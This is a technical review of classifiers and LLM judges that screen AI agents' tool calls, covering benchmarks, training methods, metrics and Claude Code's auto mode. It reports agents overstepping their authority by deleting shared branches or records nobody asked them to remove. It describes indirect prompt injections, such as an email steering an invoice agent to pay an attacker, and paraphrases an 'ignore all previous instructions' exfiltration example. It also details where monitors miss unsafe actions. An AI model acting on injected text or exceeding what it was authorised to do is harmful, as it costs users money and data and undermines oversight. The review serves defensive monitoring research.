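# Learned guardrail classifiers and LLM judges for screening the actions of AI agents

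## Agent actions, injected instructions and the two kinds of screen

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading what they return. A tool call is a single proposed action with its arguments, such as a shell command, an email with its recipient and text, or a payment with an amount and an account number. These calls have effects outside the conversation, and some are irreversible. Developers have therefore begun to add a second model, called a screen, that checks the agent's actions and can stop dangerous ones.

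The older safeguard is to ask a person before every call, but people are poor at this. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the screens around the company's coding agent, users accept 93% of permission prompts and pay less attention as they see more of them. Another option is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do no lasting damage, but such an environment isn't always available. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's computers to find weaknesses), whose target systems are live, private and impossible to reproduce.

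An agent works in a loop. The user writes a request $u$. The model proposes a call $a_1$, a harness (the ordinary software around the model) runs it, and the model reads the result $o_1$ before it proposes $a_2$. This goes on until the model stops. The full record of a run with $N$ calls is its trajectory, which Caldwell and colleagues write as

$$\tau = (u, (a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_N, o_N)).$$

When the model proposes call $k$, that record so far contains only the request and the first $k-1$ calls and their results. This partial record is the prefix, $\tau_{<k}$.

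An outsider can influence the agent through the results $o_i$. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that language models operate on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. An attacker can exploit this with an indirect prompt injection, an instruction planted in a web page, email or file that the agent will read while working. (A direct injection arrives in the user's own input.) AgentDojo is a test environment of 97 tasks in which the tools return such material. In its banking set, one task is to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one of the attacker's goals is to get as much money as possible transferred to the attacker's account.

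### Four ways to pay the invoices

Suppose a similar assistant has access to a company's mailbox, bank account and supplier records, and the user asks it to pay this month's invoices. An unsafe action is a tool call that causes harm or exceeds what the user authorised, whether or not anyone attacked the agent.

| Case | What happens | Injection present? | Unsafe action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean payment | The mailbox holds only genuine invoices, and the agent pays them correctly | No | No |
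| Ignored injection | One email tells the agent to send money to a new account; the agent pays only the genuine invoices | Yes | No |
| Followed injection | The same email arrives, and the agent makes the transfer | Yes | Yes |
| Unasked deletion | Nobody planted anything; the agent pays the invoices, then deletes supplier records it takes for duplicates | No | Yes |

The questions "Is an injection present?" and "Is the action unsafe?" have the same answer for the clean payment and the followed injection, but opposite answers for the other two cases, which don't seem to be rare.

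Agents probably ignore far more planted instructions than they follow. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures somewhat undercount the injections that agents followed, because in most scenarios an attempt counted as a success only if the agent's final reply also hid the attack. But the contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which call they had to provoke, advantages that real attackers seldom have.

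Agents can also delete things they shouldn't when no attacker is involved. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project) and the agent deleted branches on the shared server. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and lists it as one of four causes of dangerous actions, alongside honest mistakes, prompt injection and a model pursuing its own goals. Overeager actions are hard to spot because the agent is trying to help and its steps look like ordinary problem-solving.

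Some researchers build this distinction into their labels. The guard in *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) outputs one field for whether a source of risk is present and another for whether the behaviour is unsafe. Under the labelling rules in *AgentDoG* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026), a run is safe if the agent ignores an indirect injection. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), AgentDojo's recorded runs have one label for whether the agent accomplished the injected task and another for whether it accomplished the user's task. A deletion that neither the user nor an attacker asked for would not count as a successful attack under that scheme.

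### Where a screen can sit

A screen on tool results checks each email, page or file before the agent reads it. Anthropic runs such a detector, and when it finds a likely injection, it adds a warning to the text and passes both to the agent. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's open-source system, which removes the page from the agent's context altogether when it detects an injection. Removal could be the wrong remedy for the invoice assistant if the poisoned email also contains a real invoice. A screen on tool results also can't tell whether the agent will follow or ignore an injection, because the agent has not yet acted. It would also miss the unasked deletion, because there was no injection to detect.

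The next place is between the proposal of a call and its execution. Caldwell and colleagues write such a screen as a function

$$J_{\text{pre}} : (\mathcal{SP}, \varphi(\tau_{<k}, a_k)) \longrightarrow \{0, 1\},$$

where $\mathcal{SP}$ is a fixed policy and $\varphi$ selects how much of the prefix the screen gets to read along with the proposed call $a_k$. On a 0 the harness runs the call. On a 1 it refuses, and either asks the agent for something else or turns to a human. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) adds a third possible verdict, corrective feedback, with an alert to a human once the agent has used up its retries. This is the last point at which a screen can stop the transfer to the attacker, and the only one at which it can stop the deletion.

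*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google's browser uses both kinds of screen. A classifier checks every page the agent sees for injections, and a separate model checks each proposed action against the user's stated goal. This second model receives only metadata about the action and no raw web content, so that instructions from a malicious page cannot reach it directly.

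A screen can also wait until the agent is about to deliver its final reply. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) takes this approach because a long task may involve hundreds of calls in series, and checking each one adds a noticeable delay overall. By then, however, the calls have already run. In the invoice example, the screen could withhold the message that everything has been paid, but the attacker would already have the money.

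Last, a screen can read the finished run. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) assigns checks after execution to debugging, audit and recovery. They matter here mainly because so many test sets consist of finished runs. A finished run can include evidence from after the call, such as the tool's confirmation that it deleted 400 records or an apology from the agent. A screen that must decide before the call doesn't have this evidence, so a good score on finished runs does not by itself show that the same model would work well as a gate.

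### Criteria in the weights or in the prompt

Learned guards and judges can occupy any of these positions, read the same text and return the same verdict. The difference is that a judge's decision criteria are in its prompt, while a learned guard's are in its weights. Suppose the company wants to block payments to any account that isn't on an approved invoice. With a judge, someone writes that rule into the prompt of a general-purpose model. With a learned guard, someone collects agent runs, labels the payments that break the rule as unsafe, and trains a model until it reproduces the labels.

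LlamaFirewall contains both a learned guard and an LLM judge. The guard, PromptGuard 2, is a small classifier, with 86 million parameters in its larger version, that Meta trained on benign and malicious inputs to recognise the typical phrasing of attacks. The judge, AlignmentCheck, is a larger general model that checks an agent's reasoning for signs that the agent's goal has shifted. Its prompt contains instructions and a few worked examples, but it still counts as a judge because the examples don't change its weights.

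A screen's name doesn't always show which kind it is. Anthropic calls the model that vets Claude Code's actions a "transcript classifier", but it is a judge, because it is a general model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) with a long template of rules in its prompt. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) notes that some learned guards accept a written policy at the time of use, which makes them a mixed form. They still count as learned guards because training on safety labels taught them how to apply the policy.

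Learned guards differ further in their training data. Content guards, the established kind, are trained on chat prompts and responses, and typically classify the last message of a conversation. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes such models as the mainstream open-source tools for content moderation. Trajectory guards are trained on agent runs. *AgentDoG*, for instance, must label a run unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, and safe otherwise. A harmless final reply doesn't change the label.

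The difference matters because a dangerous call can contain no objectionable words. In an example from *AgentTrust* (2026), Llama Guard's verdict on `rm -rf /`, a command to delete everything on a Unix machine, depends on the surrounding text and not on whether the deletion is irreversible. The invoice assistant's transfer is a milder version of the same problem. The amount and account number look much the same in a legitimate payment as in one made by following an injected instruction, so whether the payment is safe depends on how it relates to the request and to the invoices in the mailbox.

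### Counting catches and false alarms

Suppose the assistant does 1,000 runs and a screen gives one verdict on each. The counts are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Case | Runs | Flagged by the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Clean payment | 900 | 18 |
| Ignored injection | 60 | 30 |
| Followed injection | 10 | 10 |
| Unasked deletion | 30 | 22 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are unsafe: 40 in 1,000, or 4%. Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the screen flags, 32 of 40, or 80%. (Anthropic reports the complement, the false-negative rate, which would be 20%.) The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that the screen flags, 48 of 960, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe. The screen raised 80 flags and 32 were right, so precision is 40%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in their harmonic mean,

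$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which comes to 0.53.

The 5% false-positive rate is an average over two groups. This screen flags 2% of the clean payments and half of the ignored injections, presumably because the planted text triggers it. On a test set without ignored injections, its false-positive rate would be 2%.

An injection detector used to screen the same runs for unsafe actions would do poorly even if it detected injections perfectly. It would flag the 70 runs with a planted instruction and no others. Only 10 of those are among the 40 unsafe runs, so its recall would be 25% and its precision 14%.

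Precision and F1 also change with the base rate, even if the screen's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. On a balanced test of 500 unsafe and 500 safe runs, the screen above, with its recall of 80% and false-positive rate of 5%, would raise 400 correct flags and 25 false ones. Its precision would rise from 40% to 94%, and its F1 from 0.53 to 0.86. This matters in practice because published test sets have very different base rates. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has 497 unsafe and 503 safe runs. In the ScopeJudge data, 7.7% of 4,897 tool calls are violations, and ordinary traffic probably has fewer, because the researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents out of bounds. Part of the gap arises because ATBench labels whole runs, which a single bad call can make unsafe, whereas ScopeJudge labels each call. Comparing one screen's F1 on ATBench with another's on ScopeJudge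 therefore gives little indication of which screen is better.

False-positive rates are often missing from published tables, but the class sizes allow a reader to recover them. On ATBench, Li and colleagues give the content guard LlamaGuard3-8B a precision of 85.7% and a recall of 3.8%. That works out to about 19 unsafe runs caught, 478 missed and 3 false alarms, so its flags are trustworthy and almost never come. The trajectory guard AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B has a recall of 88.9% and a precision of 59.2%, which implies false alarms on about 305 of the 503 safe runs, a false-positive rate near 61%. Its F1 of 71.1% gives no hint of that. (AgentDoG's developers also trained it on runs from a closely related generation pipeline, so if anything the test favours it.)

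Most screens produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which it counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so a fair comparison holds the false-positive rate fixed. Chennabasappa and colleagues compare the old and new versions of PromptGuard this way on a private English benchmark of jailbreaks (prompts that try to override a model's rules). At a threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts, the old version catches 21.2% of the attacks and the new one catches 97.5%. The two versions nevertheless have almost the same AUC, which summarises performance over all thresholds, at 0.987 for the old one and 0.98 for the new.

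Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the invoice screen attaches 90% confidence to 50 of its verdicts and 45 prove correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 prove correct, it is overconfident by 30 points. Expected calibration error sorts all verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, with larger bins counting for more. An operator needs this error to be small before letting the screen block some calls, pass others and send the doubtful ones to a person. An overconfident screen lets harmful calls pass without review, and an underconfident one sends reviewers more calls than they can handle. Pham and colleagues found that every public guard they tested had an error above 30 points on at least one kind of input it had not been trained on.

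Anyone deploying an agent needs to know whether a learned guard or a judge catches more unsafe actions at a false-positive rate users will tolerate, and how much labelled data that takes. The answer also depends on whose agents produced the test runs. Pham and colleagues report that a guard trained on one format frequently fails on others even when the harm is identical, and a company's agent runs will rarely be in the format of a public benchmark. Most of the evidence comes from 2026 preprints whose test sets and prompts differ, so a recall of 90% means little unless the reader knows which runs were tested, how many were unsafe, and how often the screen flagged safe ones.

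## How a learned guard is built and trained

Every learned guard starts as an existing language model. Three designs are common: a small encoder that scores a piece of text, a larger language model that writes a verdict, and small classifiers on top of a larger model whose weights stay fixed. They differ in how they turn the model's internal values into a score, which affects how easily an operator can trade missed attacks against false alarms.

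### Small encoders that score text

Meta's Prompt Guard is the best-known encoder of this type. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the first version, which Meta fine-tuned from mDeBERTa-v3-base, a multilingual model with 86 million parameters. An encoder generates no text. It splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token that takes account of the words on both sides. A final layer then turns a summary of these vectors into one raw score $z_c$ for each class $c$, such as benign and malicious, and the softmax function converts the raw scores into probabilities:

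$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}}.$$

If a guard gives an email a raw score of 2 for malicious and 0 for benign, its estimated probability that the email is malicious is 0.88. The guard flags the email if the threshold is 0.5 and lets it through if the threshold is 0.95. The operator can choose the threshold after training, for instance by running the guard on a sample of harmless emails and picking the value that only 1% of them exceed.

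This works only if the operator knows what the score measures, which wasn't obvious with the first Prompt Guard. It had separate outputs for jailbreaks and injections, and *PromptShield* (2025) reports that in manual tests the model classified "hello!" as an injection. Meta's developers explained that the "jailbreak" output was closer to the usual definition of prompt injection, so the PromptShield experiments use that one.

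Chennabasappa and colleagues report that Meta kept the DeBERTa family for PromptGuard 2 and added a 22-million-parameter version for settings where delay matters most. To improve precision on unfamiliar text, Meta also changed the training loss, borrowing from a method for recognising inputs unlike the training data. It made the step that splits text into tokens harder to exploit, since attackers can disguise a phrase by making it split in unusual places.

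An encoder like this normally scores one text at a time. *AlignSentinel* (2026), for example, tests Prompt Guard on indirect injections by passing it only the tool response. The classifier doesn't get the user's request or the proposed call, so an injection would get the same score whether the agent ignored it or followed it.

Operators can also use such a classifier without retraining it. LLM Guard, a toolkit for scanning prompts and responses, offers a DeBERTa classifier from the company ProtectAI. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) evaluates this classifier as is, as a practical reference for detectors trained on the study's own data. Because someone else tuned the classifier on other text, it makes sense for operators to reset the threshold using their own traffic.

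### Language models that write a verdict

A larger guard usually keeps the ordinary form of a chat model. Its prompt contains a description of the task, the text to check and the required output format, and the model continues with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before it produces that word, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so a developer can compute a score from the two that matter:

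$$s = \frac{p(\text{unsafe})}{p(\text{safe}) + p(\text{unsafe})}.$$

Choosing the more likely of the two words is the same as using a threshold of 0.5. An operator can change that threshold only if they can see the probabilities.

AgentDoG, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released in January 2026, has this form. It reads a whole trajectory and outputs one verdict. The laboratory built its training data from a taxonomy of risks, and *AgentDoG* criticises earlier lists for putting prompt injection and unauthorised access side by side, when prompt injection is where a risk comes from and unauthorised access is something the agent then does. The AgentDoG taxonomy separates the two and adds the resulting harm. Applied to the invoice assistant, it might look like this:

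| Dimension | Number of categories | Followed injection | Unasked deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source: where the risk comes from | 8 | Indirect prompt injection | The agent's own flawed reasoning |
| Failure mode: how the agent goes wrong | 14 | Failure to validate tool outputs | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action |
| Consequence: what harm results | 10 | Financial and economic harm | Security and system integrity harm |

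To make a trajectory, the generator draws one category from each dimension independently, which allows 1,120 combinations. It then sets whether the agent will handle the risk or fall for it, and draws a set of candidate tools. A planner model uses these to write a structured plan in which the risk could arise naturally, giving the task, the tools, the order of the steps and the point where the risk enters. For the injection that the assistant follows, the plan might put the attacker's instruction in the third email the assistant opens.

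Next, a set of models simulates the plan. One writes the user's request, one writes the agent's calls and replies, and one makes up the tools' outputs, so no real tool runs. At the planned point, the simulated tool returns the malicious text. In a safe run, the simulated agent notices the attack and defends itself, while in an unsafe run it continues without doing so. The run ends with a summary of how the attack succeeded or how the agent stopped it.

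The last step is quality control. Ordinary code discards runs with missing turns, invalid tool names or arguments that it can't parse. A language model, helped by some fixed rules, checks that each run shows the categories the generator drew for it. In an unsafe run, the harm or a clear path to it must be visible after the risk appears. About 52% of the runs pass. The laboratory says the dataset has more than 100,000 runs, but doesn't make clear whether it counted them before or after filtering. The runs use about 10,000 tools from two public collections, ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, whereas R-Judge, an earlier test set of agent runs, has 114 tools.

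This method makes labelling very easy, because the generator fixes the outcome before writing the run. But it probably also makes safe and unsafe runs easier to tell apart than real ones. The agent in an unsafe run is scripted to fail, and a real agent's mistakes may look different. The assembled trajectory also includes the closing summary, so a guard could learn to base its verdict on that last message, which a gate never receives. And in the pipeline as described, the agent in a safe run spots a risk and deals with it. Uneventful runs, such as the clean payment, make up most ordinary traffic, but the pipeline doesn't seem to include them.

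The training itself is standard supervised fine-tuning. With $x_i$ for a trajectory, $y_i$ for its label and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that label, the laboratory minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labels. If the label is "unsafe" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.9, the run adds about 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.3, so confident mistakes dominate the training. The laboratory used this loss to fine-tune three general models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters. It also trained the guard to name the three categories for a run already known to be unsafe.

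One label covers the entire run, so the loss doesn't show which step was unsafe. If the invoice assistant reads twelve emails and then makes a fraudulent transfer, the label marks only the run as a whole as unsafe. That suits auditing completed runs better than screening each action before it runs, where the guard has to allow the twelve harmless reads and block the transfer.

### What AgentDoG 1.5 changed

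The successor, from May 2026, extends the taxonomy to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and the open-source assistant OpenClaw. New categories include bypassed approval steps and malicious text hidden in a code repository. The generated runs cover 15 risk sources, 21 failure modes and 11 kinds of harm.

The guard now also writes out its reasoning before the verdict. The laboratory had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write a step-by-step rationale for every training example, then trained the guard to reproduce the rationale along with the label. If a rationale misinterprets a run, the guard may well learn that error too.

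The most striking change is in the amount of data, which fell to about 1,000 examples. *AgentDoG 1.5* selects them with an influence function, a method for estimating how training on one example would change a model's behaviour. The laboratory first wrote a small set of test prompts, each with one response that correctly identifies the risk and one that misses or misclassifies it. For each pair it computed the gradients of the loss, which describe how a small change in the weights would make either response more or less likely. The differences between these gradients, averaged with more weight on pairs where the model already leans towards the right response, give a single direction $g_{\text{guard}}$. Each candidate example $z$ has a gradient $g_z$ of its own, and its score is

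$$s(z) = g_z^\top g_{\text{guard}}.$$

A high score means that training on $z$ should push the weights towards catching risks, and the laboratory kept the highest-scoring examples.

On ATBench, the 4-billion-parameter version raises fewer false alarms than the original AgentDoG of the same size. Its recall of 80.3% and precision of 69.2% imply false alarms on about 35% of safe runs, compared with about 61% for the original. These results give no sign that this selection favoured examples that make the guard flag too much, which was possible because the test pairs reward finding a risk. But the laboratory also moved to a newer base model, Qwen3.5, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the data.

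The binary guard gets only supervised training. The version that names the categories then also gets reinforcement learning, in which it writes several answers to each case and receives a separate reward for each of the three categories it names correctly. The laboratory also trained one model on both tasks, and it separated safe from unsafe runs on ATBench with 78.4% accuracy, against 72.4% for the binary guard. Training a guard to name what went wrong seems to help it judge whether a run is safe, although the combined model was much worse at naming the categories than the version trained only for that.

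### TS-Guard, which judges one call before it runs

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, built a guard for the moment between the proposal of a call and its execution. TS-Guard reads the user's request, the earlier calls and their results, the proposed call and, where available, the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short analysis and then answers three questions in order:

1. Is the user's request harmful?
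2. Is the proposed call connected to an attack by a third party?
3. Is the call safe, controversial or unsafe?

For the transfer to the attacker's account, the right answers are no, yes and unsafe. For the unasked deletion, the first two answers are both no, so the guard must detect the danger from the call and the request alone. Its training may not have prepared it for this, because the unsafe calls in its training examples come from malicious requests or planted attacks.

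The training set has 2,193 proposed calls. Of these, 673 come from AgentAlign, a dataset of harmful and benign requests, and 1,520 from three domains of Agent Security Bench (ASB), a set of simulated workplaces with attack tools. Mou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them by reinforcement learning, using a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. For every training case the model writes 16 answers. A program compares each answer with the correct labels $h^*$, $v^*$ and $y^*$ for the three questions and computes a reward:

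$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\mathbf{1}[\hat h \neq h^*] - \tfrac{1}{3}\mathbf{1}[\hat v \neq v^*] - \tfrac{1}{3}\mathbf{1}[\hat y \neq y^*].$$

Each wrong label lowers the reward by a third of a point. The update then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Nobody has to write example rationales, since the reward depends only on the three labels.

Because the three answers have equal weight, a guard can earn more for a mistake that is worse for the operator. If it correctly says that the request is harmless and that the transfer comes from an attack, but rates the transfer safe, it earns 2/3. If it rates the transfer unsafe but blames the user and misses the attack, it earns 1/3. Still, Mou and colleagues found that rewarding all three answers gave a higher F1 and fewer false alarms than rewarding the safety rating alone. They also found that reinforcement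 learning alone generalised better than supervised fine-tuning, whether or not reinforcement learning followed it. One possible reason is that supervised training made the model's outputs less varied, which left less for reinforcement learning to select from.

TS-Guard's three-level rating also gives the operator a crude threshold: block only calls rated unsafe, or block controversial ones as well. The effect is clearest on 1,220 calls from AgentDojo, 352 of them unsafe, because the correct labels there are only safe or unsafe. When a controversial rating counts as a flag, recall is 89.5%, and the published accuracy implies a false-positive rate of about 7%. When it doesn't count, the false-positive rate falls below 1%, but recall drops to 52.8%. The operator can choose a setting in between only by reading the token probabilities, and those may not help much. Mou and colleagues measured unusually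 low uncertainty at the final judgment, so most scores probably lie close to 0 or 1.

### Feedback in place of a plain block

When LlamaFirewall detects an attack, it ends the agent's run. Mou and colleagues argue that this abandons legitimate work, because real tasks often mix normal instructions with injected ones. Their alternative, TS-Flow, adds the guard's analysis and ratings to the agent's context and lets the agent choose a different action. The analysis would show the invoice assistant that the transfer came from an instruction in an email, and the assistant could then skip the transfer and pay the genuine invoices.

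They compared the two responses on AgentDojo with the same guard and two different agents:

| Agent | Response to a flag | Attacker's tasks completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | End the run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o | Give feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No guard | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | End the run | 1.1% | 36.5% |
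| Qwen2.5-14B | Give feedback | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Feedback stops nearly as many attacks as ending the run does, and the agent completes much more of the user's work. The improvement over having no guard is less certain. It is large for GPT-4o, which attackers hijacked in more than half of the cases, and almost zero for the Qwen agent. Recent agents follow far fewer injections than GPT-4o did here, so the main benefit of feedback for them is probably that the guard no longer ruins tasks by ending them.

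In a test on ASB with injected tool results, attacks on the Qwen agent succeeded 7% of the time when it received the guard's full analysis and 26% of the time when it received only the safety rating. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can ignore the guard's feedback, so feedback is a weaker guarantee than a hard block. The extra text lengthened the input to GPT-4o by 36% and to the Qwen agent by 89%.

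The guard runs before every call, so its speed matters. Mou and colleagues timed TS-Guard against AGrail, a "guardrail agent" that works through an adaptive checklist before it approves an action. They describe AGrail as about eight times slower per check, but their table lists 8.75 seconds for AGrail and 1.36 seconds for TS-Guard, a factor of about 6.4. AGrail also ran on a larger model, GPT-4o. A single GPT-4o call with TS-Guard's prompt took 1.98 seconds, so the checklist accounts for a factor of about 4.4 and the difference in models for the rest.

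### Classification heads on a frozen model

Most of the time a generative guard takes goes into writing. A guard can avoid this by doing what the encoders do, but with a much larger model underneath. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a guard that Ant Group released in July 2026 in four sizes from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, can work either way. ("NSFA" stands for "Not Secure For Agents".)

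In its generative mode, the model writes an analysis and then lists the kinds of risk it found. Ant Group's team trained this mode first, on about 935,000 user requests and 274,000 agent responses. A pool of 74 open models wrote the original examples in pairs, one risky and one harmless but similarly worded. For example, an order to ignore all previous instructions is paired with a polite request to ignore the previous question and start over. Such pairs should stop the guard from reacting merely to the word "ignore". Machine translation then extended the set to 133 languages.

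The team next froze the model, so that its weights could no longer change, and trained the single-pass mode on top of it:

1. The frozen model reads the input once and writes nothing. The vector it computes for the last token, $e$, serves as a summary of the whole text.
2. Each broad category of risk has its own head, a tiny network with 64 hidden units. Leaving out a regularisation step that applies only during training, it computes
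$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(W_1 e + b_1)), \qquad z = W_2 h + b_2,$$
where $W_1$, $b_1$, $W_2$ and $b_2$ are the only weights that training changes.
3. Softmax turns the two numbers in $z$ into a probability that this risk is present.
4. The guard flags the text if any head's probability exceeds its threshold. The default is 0.5, and the operator can set a different one for each category.

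The guard has five heads for requests and two for responses. For a request that tells the agent to ignore its instructions, read a password file and send the contents to an outside address, the prompt injection head gives a score of 99.8%, the information theft head 97.5% and the malicious code head 0.03%.

The single-pass mode takes 45 to 57 milliseconds per text on one Nvidia A100 processor, and the generative mode takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds. The written analysis adds very little to the basic decision. On requests, it raises the largest model's F1 from 96.4% to 97.0%. It helps more with naming the right category, where it raises the average F1 from 87.4% to 91.5%. The team therefore suggests using the single-pass mode on live traffic and the generative mode for flagged cases that a person will review.

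Adding a new kind of risk takes only labelled examples and a new head, with no change to the frozen model or the existing heads. The team added a head for ordinary content safety (hate speech, violence and so on), and its F1 was within a point of the best among the models compared. They also ran 50,000 heads at once, which raised the total time from 45 to 54 milliseconds. Those heads were copies of the original five, so the test measured speed but not accuracy with that many categories. With the thresholds held fixed, each extra head can only add flags, including false ones.

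The team warns that its accuracy figures may be inflated, because it built the taxonomy, the training data and two of the three test sets. On the third set, which it adapted from public benchmarks, the largest model's single-pass F1 is 91.2%. Two thirds of the items in that set are unsafe, and the published precision and recall imply that the model wrongly flags about 37% of the safe ones. An operator would probably have to raise the thresholds well above 0.5 to reduce these false alarms.

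SingGuard-NSFA also reads only one request or one response at a time. In the invoice example, the user's request and the final message that everything has been paid are both innocent. The fraudulent transfer happens between them, in a tool call, which this version was not trained to read. The paper mentions tool calls as a possible extension.

### Why content guards miss unsafe tool calls

A content guard can have the same architecture as AgentDoG and still perform very badly on agent runs, because the chats it was trained on contained no structured calls and no harm that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent might open a customer list, save it to a file and email the file to an outside address. Each step is routine, and a guard that classifies the last message is given only an ordinary email with an attachment.

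Mou and colleagues tested two content guards on both kinds of run, and the results fit this explanation well. When the user openly asked for something harmful, Llama Guard 3 flagged 81% of the unsafe or questionable calls and Qwen3Guard flagged 85%. On the AgentDojo runs, where an injected instruction makes the agent misuse a harmless tool such as email, Llama Guard 3 flagged 22% and Qwen3Guard flagged 2%.

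A comparison within one model family also points to the training data. Llama Guard 3 and the largest AgentDoG 1.5 are both built on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. On ATBench, *AgentDoG 1.5* reports a recall of 3.8% for Llama Guard 3 and 81.2% for its own model. The Llama model without guard training reaches 89.5%, but only because it labels nearly everything unsafe, and its precision is below the share of unsafe runs in the test set. The base model therefore flagged agent runs readily, and training on chat content seems to have made Llama Guard 3 classify text without objectionable wording as safe.

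A guard built for full trajectories can also do poorly on single requests. When Ant Group's team gave the original AgentDoG single requests instead of full trajectories, the guard caught only 11% of the unsafe requests in the set adapted from public benchmarks.

Retraining the whole guard may not be necessary. The same team froze Llama Guard 3 and trained new heads on its embeddings, and its recall on risky requests to agents rose from 52.5% to 94.1%. The embeddings evidently contained much of the information needed, even though the model's original output made little use of it. But part of the gain came from flagging more requests overall, including safe ones. The F1 and recall in *SingGuard-NSFA* imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 2% to about 23% at the default threshold. The test also covered only single requests, so it doesn't show whether new heads would improve a content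 guard on long tool traces.

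## How a prompted judge reads a transcript and decides

An operator who sets up a judge writes its policy, and must also choose how much of the run the judge reads, what form its answer takes and what the harness does with that answer. In the notation used earlier, a general model $M$ receives the policy $\mathcal{SP}$ and the part of the record that $\varphi$ selects. It returns a text $r$, and ordinary code $g$ turns that text into a decision $d$:

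$$r = M\big(\mathcal{SP}, \varphi(\tau_{<k}, a_k)\big), \qquad d = g(r) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{ask}, \text{block}\}.$$

For the invoice assistant, the policy could be the earlier rule about approved invoices. The judge might read the user's request and the calls so far, and answer "allow", "block" or "unsure". The code would then run the call, refuse it or send it to a person for review. The code also needs a rule for answers that contain none of these words, since a language model can return any text.

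Anthropic has described these choices in detail for Claude Code's auto mode, released in March 2026, and outside groups have since tested it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by November.

### The habit of approving

Auto mode replaces a person who clicks "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they evidently do read some requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

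Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers rejected. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working on someone else's project and had nothing to lose from a mistake, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own code. The commands were also easy to recognise as dangerous, so the 89% rate is a poor guide to how auto mode handles ambiguous cases.

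### What reaches the judge, and what it must decide

Most calls never reach the judge. Auto mode sorts them into three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without a check.
2. File edits inside the project directory also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the judge, including shell commands, web requests, outside services and the launching of subagents (further agents that take over part of the task).

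Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that a user's own permission rules, which can deny a call, require a prompt, or allow a call, apply before the judge runs. But auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as "allow every Python command", because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the judge. By June 2026, about 43% of active command-line users had written such a rule.

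The judge's prompt is a fixed template with three slots for the customer's policy. The first lists the trusted environment, such as the company's code repositories and storage. The second lists what to block, with more than twenty default rules against actions such as mass deletion, disabling logging and sending internal data outside. The third lists exceptions, such as installing software already declared as a project requirement. A model interprets the text in these slots, so they don't set a hard boundary. Anthropic warns that one developer's exception can override an organisation's block rule, and recommends a deny rule outside the judge for anything that must never run.

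The fixed part of the template explains how to read actions and consent. The judge should assess what a command would do, not how it looks, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge evaluates the script. Anything the agent chose by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion. Before deciding, the judge checks the action against the block rules, then the exceptions, then the user's intent.

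The judge decides in up to two stages, mainly to save time and money. In the first, the model is told to err on the side of blocking and outputs a single token, either "no", which lets the call run, or "yes", which triggers the second stage. There, the same model reads the same input again, but the final instruction now asks it to reason carefully before giving a verdict.

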